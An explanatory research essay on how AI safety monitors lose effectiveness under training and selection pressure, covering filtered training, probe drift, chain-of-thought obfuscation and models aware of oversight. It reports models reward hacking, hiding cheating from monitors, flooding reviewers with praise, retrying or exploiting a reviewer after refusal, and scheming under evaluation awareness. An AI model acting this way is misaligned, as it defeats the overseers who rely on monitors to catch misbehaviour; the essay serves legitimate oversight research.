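The researchers used the monitor either to penalise flagged outputs or to filter them out of the training data. Both methods nearly eliminated the forms of the behaviour the monitor could detect but left high rates of the forms it could not. Reinforcement learning samples new outputs at every step, so filtering during training amounts to hundreds of small rounds of reuse. A bonus one-tenth the size of the reward for a correct answer was enough to give the undetected word an advantage, much as task success did in the six-round example.

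This counts as evasion here because the form of the behaviour depended on the monitor. With no monitor, the models also learned detectable forms. Evasion is defined by comparing monitors with different gaps, and two of the tasks come close to that comparison. A task about addition used the same four words as the other task, but its monitor caught "indeed" and missed the other three. In both tasks, training favoured the words that the monitor missed. A model this small is very unlikely to have worked out that a monitor existed. The combination of the filter and the bonus produced the evasion.

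Filtering did no better than a penalty at preventing this, which counts against the idea that a monitor is safe as long as its score stays out of the reward. But Ward and colleagues chose tasks and monitors for which penalties lead to evasion, and their monitors were simple rules with known gaps. The experiment shows that filtered training can lead to evasion without any intent on the model's part, but not how often this happens in practice.

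Ward and colleagues ran a larger test, but it had no filtering arm, so it shows only the effect of penalties. They trained Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic puzzle in which the model returned both its solution and the code that checked it. The monitor caught only one kind of cheating, replacing the check with one that always passes. Before reinforcement learning, the model did this on 2.0% of attempts, and on another 1.6% it deleted the rule that each number may be used only once. After training with a penalty, it never replaced the check but deleted the rule on about 26% of attempts. The monitor then had almost nothing to flag, as with the penalised agent of Baker and colleagues.

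### Keeping flagged outputs in training

Ward and colleagues propose a different use of the monitor, which they call GRAFT. The developer adds two small sets of new weights to the model and deletes one of them after training. Outputs that the monitor doesn't flag update both sets, while flagged outputs update only the set that will be deleted. The monitor never changes an output's reward.

On the arithmetic puzzle, the model replaced the check on up to 38% of attempts during training, before the deletion. After the deletion, it cheated on 1.6% of attempts, down from 4.7% at the start, and solved clearly more puzzles honestly. The method seems to work partly because the detectable cheat kept earning full reward, so the model had little to gain by finding one that the monitor would miss. A filter or a penalty removes that reward and leaves an undetected cheat as the best option.

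When the monitor flags an output, GRAFT doubles its update to the discarded weights to make up for the update that the other weights don't get. Ward and colleagues explain that without the doubling, training would push less strongly towards detected behaviour than towards undetected behaviour, so the monitor would act as an indirect reward signal. Ordinary filtering makes this difference larger, because flagged outputs produce no push at all.

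GRAFT often did worse than a penalty on the intended task. It can also fail to remove undetected cheating if what the discarded weights learn from detected cases doesn't carry over to undetected ones. When the researchers swapped the flagged and unflagged words in the addition task, the GRAFT model showed the unwanted behaviour about 60% of the time.

### Traits that survive the filter

A model trained on filtered outputs can still learn to misbehave without shifting towards the kinds of misbehaviour the monitor misses. In another experiment, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recordings of coding agents, half of which cheated. Their simulated monitor flagged a random 20% of the cheating recordings. After these were removed, about 44% of the remaining recordings still contained cheating. The model trained on them and the model trained on all the recordings were the only two that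 cheated on more than roughly 5% of new tasks in normal use. This is leakage, because the monitor's misses were random and no form of cheating was more likely to pass than any other.

The same experiment included a perfect filter, which removed every recording of cheating from the training data. When the researchers explicitly told the trained model to cheat, it did so on roughly 30% of tasks, about as often as before training. The filter prevented training from increasing the model's tendency to cheat but didn't reduce it. The researchers did only one training run per method and tested on 99 tasks, so small differences between methods mean little.

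A trait can also spread through data that shows no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment. A prompt gives a teacher model a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and the teacher then continues sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on these numbers, which never mention cats, sometimes picks up the obsession and answers a question about its favourite animal with a cat pun.

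No monitor that looks for signs of the trait in the text could filter such data, because the text has none. This too is leakage, since a monitor with different gaps would have passed the same numbers and the student would have learned the same thing. The 1/q limit doesn't prevent this either, because it applies only to how often the model writes each output on the prompts that the developer filtered, not to how training on those outputs changes the model's answers on other prompts.

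In these experiments the teacher had a trait that the student lacked, so the danger is clearest when a developer trains one model on another's filtered outputs. A model trained on its own outputs with the same prompts has no new trait to pass on. The risk is less clear if the developer generates outputs with a special prompt, filters them and leaves the prompt out of the training data, because the prompted model is in effect a different teacher.

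It is also unclear how general the effect is. Researchers have found it in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and in two smaller open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If this explanation is right, hidden traits may be less of a risk for developers who update all of a model's weights, though they would still be training on any bad examples the monitor missed.

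## How pressure reaches a monitor that is never used in training

A monitor can get worse even when developers don't use its score in the reward or train on the outputs it accepts. Training against a different monitor can change the behaviour that the unused one has to detect. Developers also consider the filter's verdicts when they decide what to change next. The 1/q bound covers neither case, because the model itself changes in both.

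### Penalties on outputs that also change the reasoning

Baker and colleagues found that an agent penalised for its chain of thought kept cheating but stopped writing about it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) shows that a similar problem can arise even when training penalises only the agent's outputs and leaves its reasoning to a held-out monitor.

The policy gradient shows why. Let z be the chain of thought, o the output, T the reward for the task and p(o) the penalty on the output. Each update is an average over samples of

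(T − p(o)) · (∇ln P(z) + ∇ln P(o | z)).

The penalty depends only on the output, but it multiplies both terms, so it also changes which chains of thought the model writes. Suppose that every attempt solves the task and earns 1 point, but loses that point if the output mentions a shortcut. Suppose also that the output mentions the shortcut 60% of the time when the model's reasoning discusses it, and 20% of the time when it doesn't. The average reward is then 0.4 when the reasoning discusses the shortcut and 0.8 when it doesn't, so training favours reasoning that leaves the shortcut out.

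Leaving p(o) out of the ∇ln P(z) term, a method called "reward targeting" in the paper, removes this effect. Spillover can still occur through the other term, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the output. A model that learns to write cleaner-looking outputs may also start to write cleaner-looking reasoning. The remedy, called "mind & face", is to use separate models for the reasoning and the output.

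The researchers tested three settings and averaged ten runs for each result. In one, Qwen3-8B had to submit the answer to a puzzle by running a script. They randomised the answers, so the model could succeed reliably only by reading the answer in the script's code. They penalised outputs that contained the word "verifier" or, in another version, outputs that a language model judged to be about reading that code. With either penalty, the model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its reasoning mentioned the code less often. In another setting, Qwen3-4B answered questions with a hint that revealed a randomised answer. After training with a penalty for mentioning the hint in its output, the model mentioned the hint much less in its reasoning but still used it.

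The remaining setting is weaker evidence. Qwen-14B had to factor the derivative of a polynomial and was penalised for writing the expanded derivative in its output. It stopped writing the expansion in its reasoning too. But a reader pointed out that the model wasn't hiding anything, because writing the expansion was itself the penalised behaviour. One of the researchers agreed that the model had changed how it reasoned and was not obfuscating.

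Together, the two remedies removed the spillover on the puzzles with little loss of reward, and restored most of the missing reasoning on the polynomials. On the questions with hints, they kept the hint visible in the reasoning but cut the training reward almost to zero. The abstract's claim that the remedies improve on ordinary training therefore holds in two of the three settings. In all three, the model could do the task without writing out the relevant reasoning. Earlier work suggests that obfuscation is much less likely when a task is too hard to do without written reasoning.

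This is closer to a blind spot that grew because two monitors look for similar things. It isn't quite evasion of the held-out monitor in the sense used here, because the reasoning would have changed in the same way if that monitor had different blind spots. Either way, the miss rate rises for a developer who filters with the held-out monitor.

### Evaded and degraded monitors

Experiments from July 2026 measured spillover between a wider range of monitors. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP-Honeypot, a set of short programming problems where the reward depends on a visible test, so a model can cheat by hard-coding the answer that passes it. Runs that stayed honest levelled off at about 60%, so models could get more reward by cheating. In each run with a penalty, the researchers subtracted one monitor's suspicion score from the reward and tracked how all the monitors changed.

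The monitors were two linear probes and two language models, Haiku 3 and the stronger DeepSeek-chat. Each language model read either the output alone or the output and the reasoning. Given a random cheating solution and a random honest one, Haiku 3 rated the cheating one as more suspicious about 90% of the time, and DeepSeek-chat about 99%.

The researchers call a monitor *evaded* if the average suspicion score of cheating solutions falls. They call it *degraded* if its scores separate cheating from honest work less well, which they measure by

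d′ = (average score of cheating work − average score of honest work) / standard deviation.

The table shows why the difference matters, assuming that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and that the developer flags everything that scores above 6.

| State of the monitor | Average score, honest | Average score, cheating | d′ | Misses at old threshold | False alarms at old threshold | Misses after resetting the threshold for 2.3% false alarms |
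|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Evaded only | 1 | 5 | 4 | 84% | Almost none | 2.3% |
| Evaded and degraded | 4 | 5.25 | 1.25 | 77% | 2.3% | 77% |
| Degraded only | 6.75 | 8 | 1.25 | 2.3% | 77% | 77% |

Resetting the threshold fully repairs a monitor that the model has only evaded, but not a degraded one, because many cheating solutions now score the same as honest ones. If nearly all outputs are honest, a developer can reset the threshold without labels by moving it until the monitor flags the usual share of outputs. But this gives no warning of degradation, because the monitor will flag that share whether or not its scores still separate cheating from honest work.

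The last row resembles one of the actual runs, in which the researchers trained against Haiku 3 reading both the reasoning and the output. The model began to write, hundreds of times, that its code was perfect and excellent, which completely fooled Haiku 3. DeepSeek-chat rated honest solutions as more suspicious than before, probably because the model now wrote about them in the same way. When it read both reasoning and output, its d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, which cut its success rate at picking out the cheating solution from 99.6% to 81%. If its scores were normally distributed, the miss and false alarm rates at the threshold where they are equal would have risen from about 3% to about 27%. The probes ended up rating everything as suspicious and could no longer tell cheating solutions from honest ones.

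Most monitors degraded slightly even when the researchers trained against none of them, so the researchers subtracted this effect before comparing runs. After this correction, training against a probe degraded all the language-model monitors, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe, and training against Haiku 3 degraded the probes. Training against DeepSeek-chat improved most of the other monitors. The model being trained rarely evaded DeepSeek-chat, but when DeepSeek-chat's scores for cheating did fall, the other language-model monitors' scores tended to fall at least as much. Evasion also seemed to spread between monitors more than degradation did. If so, a held-out monitor may often remain useful after its developer resets the threshold.

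The researchers warn against relying heavily on the result for any one of these pairings. They ran a few dozen training runs on one model in one environment, the error bars are wide, and most comparisons include only runs in which the model cheated more than 10% of the time at some point. They also say they couldn't have predicted whether training against a probe would help or harm the language-model monitors. Developers therefore have good reason to measure spillover rather than assume that two monitors are independent because they work differently.

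Measuring this pressure requires a check on behaviour that doesn't rely on the monitors. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) found that the cheating rate ranged from about 9% to about 94% of attempts across training runs with the same median monitor score of zero.

### Fine-tuning with no monitor involved

Some monitors get worse after training that has nothing to do with monitoring. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted linear probes to two small open models, updated the models in up to twelve ways and retested the unchanged probes. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. AUC fell by at least five percentage points in 43–54% of cases after fine-tuning, but in only 1–3% of cases after quantization, which stores the weights at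 lower precision without further training. Probes for private information degraded the most, and probes for whether a model should refuse a request degraded the least.

Probes refitted to the updated models regained a median of 98% of the lost accuracy. Duan also tested an easier repair that needed no labels. It ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the result. In a targeted test, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

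A decline in a probe's performance after training is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to hide anything. Drift of this kind can't explain the declines in the July experiments, because those probes read the trained model's text through a frozen copy of the original model. Because probes can drift, a developer who filters with one should retest it after every round of fine-tuning, even if the training used no monitor.

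### Restoring what a monitor could see

Refitting a probe often works even after a model has been trained directly against it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, describe three ways such a probe can fail. The concept it detects can move to a different direction in the model's activations, where a new linear probe can find it. The concept can survive in a nonlinear form, which only a more complex probe can detect. Or it can disappear from the layer the probe reads. In most of their settings, a refitted linear probe recovered the concept. The original probe also stayed largely reliable when the researchers used its score only as a reward, so that training could not adjust the activations directly to lower the score.

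*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports training models with up to 14 billion parameters against probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. The models quickly evaded fixed probes without much change in behaviour. With continuously updated probes, their behaviour improved, and a newly trained probe could still detect the targeted concept about as well as in the original model. In small models, the evidence so far is therefore against Neel Nanda's worry that training against a continually refitted probe could leave a model that no probe can read.

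A chain of thought is harder to repair, because no new monitor can read what the model didn't write. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, therefore retrain the model. They sample several chains of thought and outputs for each prompt, and reward each chain z by

[ln P(o | z) − ln(average of P(o | z′) over all the sampled chains z′)] / length of o,

where o is the output that followed z. The reward is high if a chain makes its own output much more likely than the other chains would. A vague chain that could precede any output earns almost nothing. No monitor's verdict enters the reward, so it doesn't teach the model what a particular monitor misses. A separate constraint limits how far the model can change the outputs that follow a given chain, which makes it costly to invent a private code.

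Anwar and colleagues tested this on models they had deliberately made hard to monitor. One was a coding model trained to cheat on tests while evading a monitor of its reasoning. Another was a customer-service model, fine-tuned on documents about monitoring, that denied product defects and concealed this in its reasoning. The last column multiplies the average rates to estimate how much misbehaviour went undetected.

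| Model | Share of outputs that were bad | Share of bad outputs caught | Bad and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, before | 86.3% | 1.4% | 85% |
| Coding, after | 26.6% | 37.4% | 17% |
| Customer service, before | 55.6% | 39.5% | 34% |
| Customer service, after | 24.5% | 93.1% | 1.7% |

Most of the gain in coding came from better behaviour. If the model had kept cheating at the old rate, 54% of its outputs would still have been undetected cheating. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%, but they reached 20% without the constraint.

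The researchers also retrained a model whose reasoning had become less informative because of a reward for brevity. On a set of science questions, retraining recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability. The damage can therefore be partly reversed, but the researchers had caused it themselves and knew where to look. They haven't shown that the repair survives further training.

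### Twenty equally good recipes

Suppose no training signal includes a monitor, but the developer checks how often the filter flags each version of the model and keeps the training recipe with the fewest flags. The developer tries 20 recipes, all with a true flag rate of 5%, and measures each on 1,000 outputs. Chance alone gives each measurement a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so the lowest of the 20 will average between 3.7% and 3.8%. The developer may think the chosen recipe has cut flags by a quarter, when it is no better than the others.

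This is regressional Goodhart with recipes in place of outputs. It does little harm in itself, because the chosen recipe is as good as any other. Testing the winner on 1,000 new outputs would correct the mistake.

Testing on new outputs doesn't help if a recipe exploits a blind spot in the monitor. Suppose 5% of the original model's outputs are bad and the monitor catches 90% of them. Recipe A reduces bad outputs to 3%. Recipe B leaves them at 5% but turns half of them into a kind that the monitor always misses. Ignoring false alarms, the monitor flags 2.7% of A's outputs and 2.25% of B's. The developer picks B, and a larger test would only make them more confident in that choice.

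The chance of selecting a model that evades the filter depends on where the recipes come from. MacDermott argues for testing whole models on the assumption that each new recipe is a random draw. Choosing the best of 20 random recipes can make any given result at most 20 times as likely, so if one recipe in 10,000 produces a model that evades the filter, the developer will end up with such a model at most 0.2% of the time. But developers usually build on what worked. If they make 20 random changes to the current recipe, keep the best and repeat this for five rounds, the limits for each round multiply, and a result can become up to 3.2 million times as likely.

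Even that limit assumes that the changes are random. A developer who reads the flagged outputs will aim changes at them, and may find the cause of the misbehaviour or only remove its visible signs. If the monitor flags reasoning that mentions a "verifier", the developer could fix the task so that reading the answer no longer works, or could delete training examples that contain the word, and either change will reduce the number of flags.

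### How repeated use leaks a test

Statisticians have studied a similar problem with holdout sets, which are data set aside to test a model after fitting it. A holdout set gives a fair estimate of the model's performance if the analyst chose the model without using that set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain how the estimate stops being fair when the result of one test influences what the analyst tries next.

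An extreme example is a test of 1,000 yes/no questions whose answers are coin flips, so nobody can truly do better than 50%. A contestant submits 100 random answer sheets and sees only their scores. The contestant then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below half and answers each question by majority vote of all 100 sheets. The combined sheet will score about 60% on this test but 50% on any new one. A developer who tries 100 small changes on the same 1,000 outputs, keeps those that seemed to reduce flags and combines them does something similar by accident.

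If the developer fixes k recipes in advance and tests each on n outputs, the probability that any measured rate is off by more than ε is at most

2k·exp(−2ε²n).

For 1,000 outputs and 95% confidence, this allows an error of 4.3 percentage points with one recipe and 5.8 with 20. The formula doesn't apply directly when each recipe depends on earlier results, but Dwork and colleagues show how to extend it. If everything the developer has learned from the test fits into b bits, there are at most 2^b possible next recipes, and the test has to be reliable for all of them. After 20 pass/fail results, there are about a million, and the allowed error rises to 9.4 points. These are worst-case limits, so typical errors will be much smaller.

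For the same reason, telling the developer less should help. Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, which limits what an analyst learns from the holdout set. If a result on the training data agrees with the holdout result, the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the analyst receives the holdout result with added noise. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a similar rule for machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit predictions many times and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Their algorithm publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin. With k submissions, its error grows no faster than the cube root of log k, while the worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard grows like √k.

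### Competitions as a guide to monitors

Overfitting to a leaderboard may be milder in practice than these limits allow. Blum and Hardt examined the submissions to a real Kaggle competition and found little overfitting. The errors on the ordinary leaderboard were mostly within the range expected from chance. This is only one competition, but it fits the idea that people trying to solve a problem don't usually behave like the contestant with the random answer sheets.

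This may not carry over to safety monitors. In a competition, the organisers hold the correct answers, so a high score on new data means good predictions. A monitor makes systematic errors, and a model can exploit them to do well on any amount of new data, as in recipe B. Kaggle's final ranking also uses a private part of the test set, which exposes anyone who has overfitted the public part. A developer often has no comparable measure of whether a model is misaligned.

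Known examples of bad behaviour are also scarce. Anthropic measured the 17% miss rate of its command classifier on 52 commands. If a developer compared 20 versions of a classifier on a set of that size, and all had a true miss rate of 17%, the best would appear to miss only about 8%. A developer who used that figure to choose a threshold would let through about twice as many bad commands as expected.

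### From a loss term to an occasional check

A monitor is of little use if nobody acts on its output, and almost any action puts some pressure on later models. The practices below are listed roughly from most pressure to least.

| Practice | How the monitor affects the next model |
|---|---|
| Subtract its score from the reward | Directly, in every update |
| Train on the outputs it accepted | Through the choice of training examples |
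| Search automatically for the recipe with the fewest flags | Through the choice of recipe in each round |
| Read flagged outputs and edit the data or prompts | Through whatever the developer learns from the outputs |
| Find the cause of a flag and fix the task or reward | Through a change that should work whatever the monitor can see |
| Check a reserved monitor and stop or roll back if it raises an alarm | Through a few pass/fail decisions |

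The order isn't strict. An automated search over thousands of recipes could exert more pressure than a single round of training on accepted outputs, and a careless edit to the data could do more harm than either. Some critics of the distinction between training and validation compare repeated selection of recipes to evolution, which also optimises without following a gradient. The comparison is fair for a long search, but a developer who can afford only a handful of large training runs will exert little pressure this way.

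A developer with several monitors could use some to compare recipes and reserve the best monitors for raising the alarm. In the July experiments, monitors tended to degrade gradually, which suggests checking the reserved monitors during training as well as at the end. These checks need not leak much information if the developer uses them only to decide whether to stop. Ten checks that each end in "continue" or "stop" have only 11 possible histories, since the run ends at the first "stop". More information leaks if the developer restarts with a new recipe after each alarm until one raises no alarm.

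## When the model knows about the filter

Stricter selection gives a monitor's errors more influence, but it doesn't change what the model writes. A model that knows about the filter can write different outputs. Let P(x) be the probability that the model writes x when it doesn't know about the filter, and P*(x) the probability when it does. Filtering still makes no output more than 1/q times as likely, but this bound is now relative to P*, and it does not limit how far P* is from P.

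In the earlier example, 10% of outputs were bad, and the monitor missed 10% of the bad ones and flagged 1% of the good ones. Suppose the miss rate rises to 60% once the model knows about the monitor. This would happen if 56% of the bad outputs took a form that always passes and the rest passed as often as before. The overall pass rate would then rise from 90.1% to 95.1%, and the limit on how much filtering can favour any output would tighten from a factor of 1.11 to 1.05. This guarantee looks better, but the monitor would catch only 40% of the bad outputs, down from 90%.

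A developer who measured the 10% on a model unaware of the filter has an accurate figure for that model's outputs, but it doesn't measure how the monitor performs on outputs from a model that knows about the filter. Testing the monitor on more of the old outputs would make the figure more precise without fixing this problem.

### An agent that selects first

The social scientist Donald Campbell observed that the more people rely on an indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. Manheim and Garrabrant turn this into a small model with a regulator and an agent:

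M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A · X.

The regulator wants G_R but selects on the metric M_R, which includes an error X. The agent wants G_A. It sees the regulator's metric, chooses its own metric M_A and selects before the regulator does. For a filter, M_R is the monitor's score, X is the monitor's error and G_A is the model's goal.

An agent that selected on M_A alone would gain nothing on average, because M_A is high both when G_A and X are high and when both are strongly negative, and over all states these cases cancel out. But states with a negative X tend to score badly, so the regulator's threshold removes most of them. The high-M_A states that remain are mostly those in which the agent gets what it wants and the error is in its favour.

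Manheim and Garrabrant give no numbers, but a simple case shows how little the agent has to do. Let G_R, G_A and X be independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent discards the states in which G_A and the agent's estimate of X have opposite signs, which is half of them. The regulator then accepts the 10% of remaining states with the highest M_R. In the last two rows of the table, the agent's goal is the exact opposite of the regulator's.

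| The agent's goal | What the agent knows about X | Average G_R of accepted states | Average G_A of accepted states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the regulator's | Nothing | 1.24 | 0 |
| Unrelated | An estimate with correlation 0.5 | 1.24 | 0.39 |
| Unrelated | Exact value | 1.24 | 0.72 |
| Opposite | Nothing | 1.24 | −1.24 |
| Opposite | Exact value | 0.76 | −0.76 |

When the goals are unrelated, the agent gains 0.72 standard deviations and the regulator loses nothing. The scores have the same distribution as before, so a regulator who watched only the scores would notice no change. The regulator is harmed when the goals conflict, and in the last row it loses more than a third of what selection used to achieve.

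A model that knows about the filter can exploit the monitor's errors only as far as it can predict them. It can't predict chance errors, but it can target blind spots it knows about. Two monitors with the same miss rate on a model unaware of the filter could therefore perform very differently on one that is aware of it.

The paper adds that the correlation between G_A and M_A is zero over all states but positive among the states the regulator selects, where it reaches 0.85 in this example. The paper claims this for a normal X with any mean, but the correlation over all states is zero only if X averages zero. If the monitor tends to be too lenient, selecting on M_A already helps the agent before the regulator acts.

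### What it costs to pass

Manheim and Garrabrant's agent selects at no cost. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) study a similar game in which changing an input has a cost. One player, Jury, publishes a classifier. The other, Contestant, sees it and may change his input from x to y at cost c(x, y) before Jury classifies it. Contestant receives 1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, so he changes a rejected input only if he can reach an accepted one at a cost below 2. Jury aims to classify the original input correctly.

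Their example is a school that looks at how many books a pupil's parents own, because the number correlates with success at school. Parents who learn this can buy more books. Suppose the school wants pupils from homes with more than 100 books, and any parent would buy up to 50 books to get a place. With a cutoff of 100, pupils from every home that started with more than 50 books get in. If the school raises the cutoff to 150, only homes that started with more than 100 books will reach it, so the school admits the pupils it wanted.

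A developer could likewise set a stricter threshold in anticipation of evasion, but this penalizes anyone who doesn't game the test. The school now turns away a child whose parents own 120 books and buy no more, and a stricter monitor would flag more of the honest outputs of a model that isn't trying to evade it. Hardt and colleagues find efficient ways to design the classifier for some cost functions, but prove that for general cost functions even an approximately optimal design is computationally intractable.

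How hard it is for a misbehaving model to pass the filter depends largely on how much of its own aim it has to give up. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where a spammer who removes a link to malware also removes the point of the message. Their classifier did better than a standard one even when spammers gamed it only a little and its assumptions about how hard gaming would be were only roughly right. By the same logic, a monitor that reads actions should be harder to evade than one that reads only reasoning, because the harmful action still has to take place.

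In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) add audits to this game. In their example, earning a credential lowers an applicant's payoff by 0.6, and overstating his assets lowers it by 0.2. Acceptance adds 1 and getting caught subtracts 1, so being caught leaves him 2 worse off than being accepted. If the auditor catches 5% of false claims, lying lowers his expected payoff by 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, which is less than 0.6, so he lies. If the auditor catches 40%, lying lowers it by 1.0, so he earns the credential. The switch comes at 20%, where the expected loss from getting caught equals the 0.4 he saves by lying. Since audits also accuse some honest people, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best amount of auditing is the least that deters gaming.

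It is unclear what would serve as the penalty for an AI model. Shutting a model down or rolling back its work would deter it only if it expected this to happen and the loss mattered to its aims.

### Conditions for evasion without training

A model that has never trained on a monitor's verdicts can still evade the monitor if it has an aim that conflicts with the developer's, knows or believes something about what the monitor flags, and can shape its outputs accordingly. In the table above, an agent without a conflicting goal does the regulator no harm, and an agent that knows nothing about X gains nothing. An agent that couldn't choose between states would also gain nothing.

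The conflicting aim can be an ordinary one. If a coding agent is trying to finish a task and the monitor blocks the quickest route, the agent has a conflicting aim until the task ends.

All three conditions also have to hold for the same output. If each held independently for 30% of bad outputs, all three would hold for only 2.7%. But they are probably not independent, since a more capable model is likely to be better both at working out how developers oversee it and at controlling what it writes.

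### How a model finds out

One source of this knowledge is training text, because developers write publicly about monitoring and models train on much of what people publish. This training changes the model's weights without using any monitor's score. The customer-service model of Anwar and colleagues, which hid product defects in its reasoning, had learned about monitoring from documents in this way. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) reports that Haskins and colleagues trained models on documents about monitoring and found that those with more control over their reasoning were more likely to obfuscate. This suggests that knowledge and ability together make obfuscation more likely, as the three conditions would imply. The researchers chose those documents deliberately, so the finding doesn't show how much a model learns about monitoring from ordinary training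 text.

A developer can also use the model's instructions to tell it about the monitor. This allows the clearest experiments, because researchers can run the same model on the same tasks with and without that information.

The remaining source of information about the filter is a rejection during a task. Hardt and colleagues doubted that secrecy could protect a classifier, partly because outsiders can often infer the rule from its decisions. An agent that tries again after a refusal could do the same. Suppose each bad command has a 10% chance of passing and the agent stops after three attempts. If the attempts are independent, at least one passes 27% of the time. If the agent learns from each refusal, so that its second attempt passes 30% of the time and its third 50%, at least one passes 69% of the time.

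The model's weights stay the same, but each attempt comes from a different distribution, so the earlier resampling calculations would understate the risk. An explanation gives the agent more information than a bare refusal does, but an honest agent needs the explanation to find an acceptable alternative, which is why systems like Claude Code provide one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of the company's most capable released model, includes a test of this situation. Each run began just after a reviewing model had refused a command and told the agent not to try anything similar. At the highest reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs. Nearly all of these attempts repeated much the same command, which looks more like persistence than strategy. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited a weakness in the reviewer's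 setup. Astra did not try to get around the refusal in any run, and it could not have trained on the test because OpenAI built it after Astra's training had ended.

### Awareness of tests and monitors

Most of the evidence on how a model's knowledge affects its behavior concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research with OpenAI, describes training two models to read and reason about a rule against scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, before acting. In tests, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but OpenAI warned that greater situational awareness might account for some of the drop. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports the researchers' finding that awareness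 of the test itself lowered the rate of covert action.

Such awareness appears more often in the reasoning of recent models. Apollo Research found it in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

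Awareness was rarer in more realistic conditions. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with simulated tools, and found signs of awareness in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Excluding the tasks on which either model showed awareness widened the gap slightly, so the awareness the models wrote down doesn't explain Astra's better result, though awareness they didn't write down still could.

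A model can recognise a test without having any information about the filter it will face in use. Test recognition still matters here because a monitor's miss rate usually comes from tests. If a model behaves differently when a task looks like a test, that rate may be based on outputs the model wouldn't produce in use.

There is less evidence on how models behave when they know about a specific monitor. In one evaluation, OpenAI found that telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it shorten that reasoning disproportionately, which occasionally let it get past monitors that read only the reasoning. OpenAI also reports some cases in which Astra, unlike Sol, tried to evade monitoring merely because it knew it was being monitored, but doesn't say how common these cases were.

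### Control over written reasoning

Evidence on models' ability to control their reasoning changed considerably during 2026. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* introduced tests of whether models can follow instructions about their reasoning, such as solving a genetics problem without mentioning the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only 5% of the time. Models were much better at following such instructions in their final outputs. Mishra (2026), in *Reasoning models struggle to control chains of thought*, reports that the difficulty remained even when researchers told the models about monitoring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this limitation as reassuring.

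Six months later, the results were much less reassuring. On the same kind of test, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. These figures cover only chains of thought of between 750 and 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), to keep length roughly constant, because longer reasoning is harder to control.

Some of the earlier limitation may have come from how models habitually begin their reasoning. Van Deventer and colleagues found that two open models began with "Okay" over 98% of the time, even when their instructions ruled it out. Preventing the usual openings raised average compliance from 8% to 25% in one model and from 3% to 23% in the other, and adding examples raised it to 49% and 37%. Tests that rely on instructions alone can therefore underestimate how much control a model has over its reasoning.

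But following an instruction about style is different from hiding something. Across twelve models, Van Deventer and colleagues found that models that were good at adding or restyling text in their reasoning tended to be easier to monitor, if anything, while those that were good at leaving things out were often harder to monitor. Models good at one were, on the whole, slightly worse at the other, so an average over both kinds of test is a poor measure of evasion. Astra's improvement is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because OpenAI found it across all eight types of instruction, which include avoiding particular words.

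*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) examines the link more directly. The researchers trained the open model gpt-oss-20b to control its reasoning. They then measured how often it left out evidence a monitor would need when nobody had asked it to hide anything, and how well it could leave out such evidence when asked. According to the title, a model with more control over its reasoning can reveal less even if nobody trained it to evade.

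The source of Astra's control is unclear. This control grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. If so, a developer can keep a monitor out of every training signal and still produce a model better able to evade it. Indirect pressure is another possible source, since OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in training, and penalties on outputs can also change the model's reasoning.

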